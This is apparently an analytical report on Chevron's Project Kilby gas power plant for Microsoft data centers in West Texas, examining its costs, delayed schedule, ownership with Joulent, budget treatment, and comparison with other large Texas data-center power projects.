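Neither company has said how much it has spent on Kilby. As an illustration, if the turbines cost $300 per kilowatt, 2.67 GW of them would cost about $800 million, and a buyer that had paid 30% would have spent $240 million. Design, permits and site work might add 2% of the plant's $7 billion cost, or $140 million. The total of $380 million would be a little over 5% of the plant's cost.

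The owners could recover much of that if they stopped now, because other developers want turbines and Joulent has other projects that could use them. The design work and the permit would be worth little anywhere else. But halfway through construction, the owners would have spent about $3.5 billion, partly on foundations and pipes that could not be moved.

Money the owners can't recover makes approval more likely, because it no longer counts as a cost of going ahead. If all $380 million were lost either way, finishing the plant would cost another $6.6 billion for the same income, and the return on that remaining money would be about 16% instead of 15%. This small increase would not be enough to justify the project if the construction bids came in 20% too high.

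### How the dates moved

| Date of the plan | Investment decision | First power | Planned size |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | No date given | By the end of 2027 | Up to 4 GW, at sites not yet chosen |
| November 2025 | Early 2026, moved from the end of 2025 | 2027 | Up to 5 GW in West Texas |
| June 2026 | By the end of 2026 | 2028 | 2.67 GW, with full output in 2031 |
| July 2026 | "Later this year" | 2028 | 2.67 GW |
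| December 2026 | Not yet announced | 2028 | 2.67 GW |

The investment decision is now about a year later than Chevron first said, and first power has moved from 2027 to 2028. In his July update, Jeff Gustavson gave no reason for the delays.

Chevron did not make its investment decision in early 2026, most likely because the contract took longer than it had hoped. Chevron wanted a signed customer before deciding to build. In November 2025, it was in exclusive talks with a customer and may have expected to sign within weeks, but signing took another seven months.

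The permit would probably have caused a delay anyway, because Energy Forge One had applied for it only in October 2025. To approve the plant in early 2026, Chevron would have had to commit billions of dollars before it knew whether it could build. Delivering first power in 2027 would have required very fast construction once the permit arrived.

The 2028 date looks achievable for the small turbines, because a developer can often have machines of that size running 12 to 18 months after work starts on the site. If the commissioners approve the permit on 16 December and Chevron decides soon afterwards, the first power could come between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2028. A delay of a few weeks past Chevron's year-end target would matter very little. But if the commissioners order a 180-day hearing, work might not start until late summer 2027, and first power could slip to early 2029.

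The large turbines take longer to install, so first power in 2028 would be weak evidence that they are on schedule. The first large turbine's start date will be a better test.

### Who owns the plant and who pays for it

Press reports mentioned both a 50-50 joint venture and Engine No. 1's option on half the project, so it was unclear whether Joulent had exercised that option. Chevron's budgeting for the plant suggests that Joulent has exercised it or soon will.

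Chevron's organic budget covers the projects it controls, while its affiliate budget covers its share of spending by companies it owns jointly with others, such as its chemicals venture with Phillips 66. For 2026, Chevron (2025) placed most of its power spending in the organic budget, under American oil and gas production. The December article in Al-Eqtisadiah put Kilby under affiliates, and in July, Eimear Bonner said it was in both budgets. This would be consistent with Chevron beginning the project alone and then bringing in a partner with an equal share.

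The same article calls Kilby a joint project with Microsoft and Joulent, which could suggest that Microsoft owns part of the plant. Chevron's June announcement names Microsoft only as the customer.

Part of the $2 billion cut in Chevron's spending on American oil and gas production may be power spending that has moved to the affiliate budget. A Chevron official quoted by Offshore Engineer, however, attributed the cut to greater efficiency and one fewer drilling rig in North Dakota.

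Kilby's share of the 2027 money is not public, but the affiliate budget limits it. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, that budget will rise by 73% to about $2.6 billion, with 20% for Venezuela and 25% for chemicals. That leaves about $1.4 billion for the Tengiz oil field in Kazakhstan and for New Energies, the division that includes Kilby. Tengiz was due to receive about $375 million in 2026, a quarter of that year's affiliate budget. If it receives a similar amount in 2027, New Energies will have about $1 billion.

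Kilby will get only part of the $1 billion, because the division has other projects. Still, the total is far more than a developer needs for permits and drawings. Chevron appears to be planning on a year of construction, which would require approval by early 2027.

The affiliate budget is in addition to Chevron's organic spending, which the company has set at $18 billion to $21 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Chevron Targets Up to $19.5 Billion in Organic Capital Spending for 2027* (2026) gives the 2027 organic budget as $18.5 billion to $19.5 billion. Chevron's spending on Kilby through the joint venture therefore doesn't count toward the $21 billion limit, and only Kilby spending in the organic budget competes directly with oil projects for money under that limit.

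Chevron can easily afford its share. Half of a $7 billion plant is $3.5 billion, or about $700 million a year if the owners spread the cost over five years. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, Chevron's operations brought in $19.7 billion in cash before changes in working capital, and it paid off more than $8 billion of debt. If Chevron turns Kilby down, it will be because of the return or the risk. It has many other uses for its capital, including Guyana, Argentina and possibly Iraq.

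Joulent has less capital than Chevron. Without loans, its half of the plant would also cost $3.5 billion, twice the $1.75 billion that National Grid Ventures agreed to pay for a stake in the company. If lenders covered 60% of the plant's cost, each owner would need only $1.4 billion. National Grid's money would then cover Joulent's share, provided it goes into the company and not to existing shareholders. Joulent therefore has more reason than Chevron to want project financing in place before construction is far along.

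Lenders will want most of the items in the first table completed, and they will study the unpublished parts of the Microsoft contract, especially the termination clause. A large loan to Kilby would be good evidence that those terms are strong, since the lenders will have read them.

### Other large projects in Texas

Several Texas developers have announced power projects larger than Kilby. In August 2026, Blum listed three of them as having no customers. The Abilene campus that Crusoe built for OpenAI and Oracle, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate program, had its customers from the start.

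| Project | Customer | Power supply | Permits and construction | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilby, Reeves County | Microsoft | 19 gas turbines | Permit and construction both await approval | Permit and investment decision |
| Project Matador, near Amarillo | None as of August | Gas first, nuclear later | Air permit for about 6 GW, early work on the site | First prospective tenant canceled its funding |
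| GW Ranch, Pecos County | None as of August | Gas, batteries and solar | Air permit for 7.65 GW | No customer |
| Data City, near Laredo | None as of August | Gas, with hydrogen planned later | First 300 MW originally planned for 2026 | No customer |
| Stargate, Abilene | OpenAI, through Oracle | Grid connection and about 360 MW of gas turbines on site | First buildings in use since September 2025 | Planned expansion went to Microsoft |

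GW Ranch, one county over from Kilby, has a permit to build almost three times as much capacity but still had no customer. Permits are evidently much easier to get than customers. Hyperscalers can choose among dozens of sites, and a permit is little evidence that the developer can get turbines or pay for the plant.

Fermi America, the developer of Matador, has a harder task than Chevron because it plans to provide both the power and the data center sites. It needs a tenant's lease to borrow against, but a tenant wants evidence that the power will arrive. Fermi tried to solve this with an advance from its first prospective tenant, but the tenant later canceled it. Chevron did not need an advance from Microsoft to continue its project.

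The Stargate campus opened first partly because it used the grid. Its on-site turbines supply less than a third of the 1.2 GW it needs at full size, so Crusoe did not have to finish a large power plant before OpenAI could start work. Relying on the grid has become much less attractive since Texas paused new grid connections for large data centers.

Microsoft's other campus, which Crusoe is building in Abilene with its own 900 MW plant, is the closest comparison to Kilby. If both projects keep to their schedules, Microsoft will have experience running a large campus on dedicated gas power before Kilby starts.

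### Whether Kilby is the only project of its kind

In July, Gustavson told investors that few data center projects had secured long-term commitments for behind-the-meter power and that "only one is at multi gigawatt scale: Project Kilby". The three Texas projects without customers support his claim, as does Crusoe's plant, which is below multi-gigawatt scale.

However, the claim depends on what counts as a project. In October 2025, the power company VoltaGrid announced that it would supply 2.3 GW of gas generation to the data centers of Oracle, a large cloud company. That is nearly as much as Kilby. VoltaGrid plans to spread its machines over more than one site, so Gustavson could fairly say that no single project there is of Kilby's size. But an investor assessing Chevron's competition in this business should still count the deal.

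Project Jupiter, a campus in southern New Mexico for OpenAI and Oracle, is a harder case for Chevron's claim. Its developers have planned more than 2 GW of gas-fueled power at one site. The project would contradict Gustavson's statement if its power supplier had a long-term contract by July. The claim also leaves out technology companies that own their generators, because they don't need a contract to buy power from someone else.

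Chevron's lead may be short, because Permian Link, the pipeline due in 2030, is to supply power plants for an unnamed hyperscaler. The pipeline's 2.8 billion cubic feet of gas a day would be enough for almost 14 GW at Kilby's rate of consumption. Some of those plants may serve the grid, but investors probably would not have approved such a pipeline without a firm commitment from someone.

Gustavson's claim is therefore plausible if read narrowly. In July, Kilby was probably the largest single plant with a published long-term contract to serve one data center campus off the grid. This reading covers only contracts, and Crusoe was further along in construction.

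### Plans to repeat the model

Gustavson called Kilby "a repeatable model" and said Chevron was in advanced discussions with "existing and potential customers" about similar projects. Microsoft is Chevron's only announced customer for this kind of power, so the word "existing" suggests that the two companies are discussing a second plant or an expansion. He also said Chevron would put "value over growth", which leaves it free not to sign any of these deals.

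Chevron can reuse much from Kilby for a second plant, including the contract, the engineering and the staff who negotiated with Microsoft, but not the early turbine order. A second plant of the same design would therefore probably have to wait until 2031 for its large turbines, unless the partners have more turbines than they have announced. They could start sooner with small turbines, but a 1 GW plant would need 27 Titan 350s, not counting any reserve.

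Money would limit Joulent long before it limited Chevron. At Kilby's reported cost of $2,800 per kilowatt, the 25 GW that Joulent hopes to develop would cost about $70 billion. If Joulent owned half and borrowed 60% of its share, it would have to raise the other $14 billion, nearly three times the company's value in July. It would need to sell more shares, bring in partners or own a smaller part of each plant.

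If Chevron took the other half and spread the cost over ten years, it would spend $3.5 billion a year without loans or $1.4 billion with them. Bonner said the company's long-term range had allowed for "a power project", in the singular, and that the range was enough for the options then under consideration. The 2027 organic budget is about $2 billion below the top of that range. Chevron could probably fit in a second plant, especially through the affiliate budget, but a 25 GW program would make power one of its largest investments.

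Kilby, the first plant, will not deliver power before 2028 or run at full size before 2031. If Chevron signs a contract for a second plant in 2027, it and the customer will be relying on a design that has not yet supplied a data center through a Texas summer.
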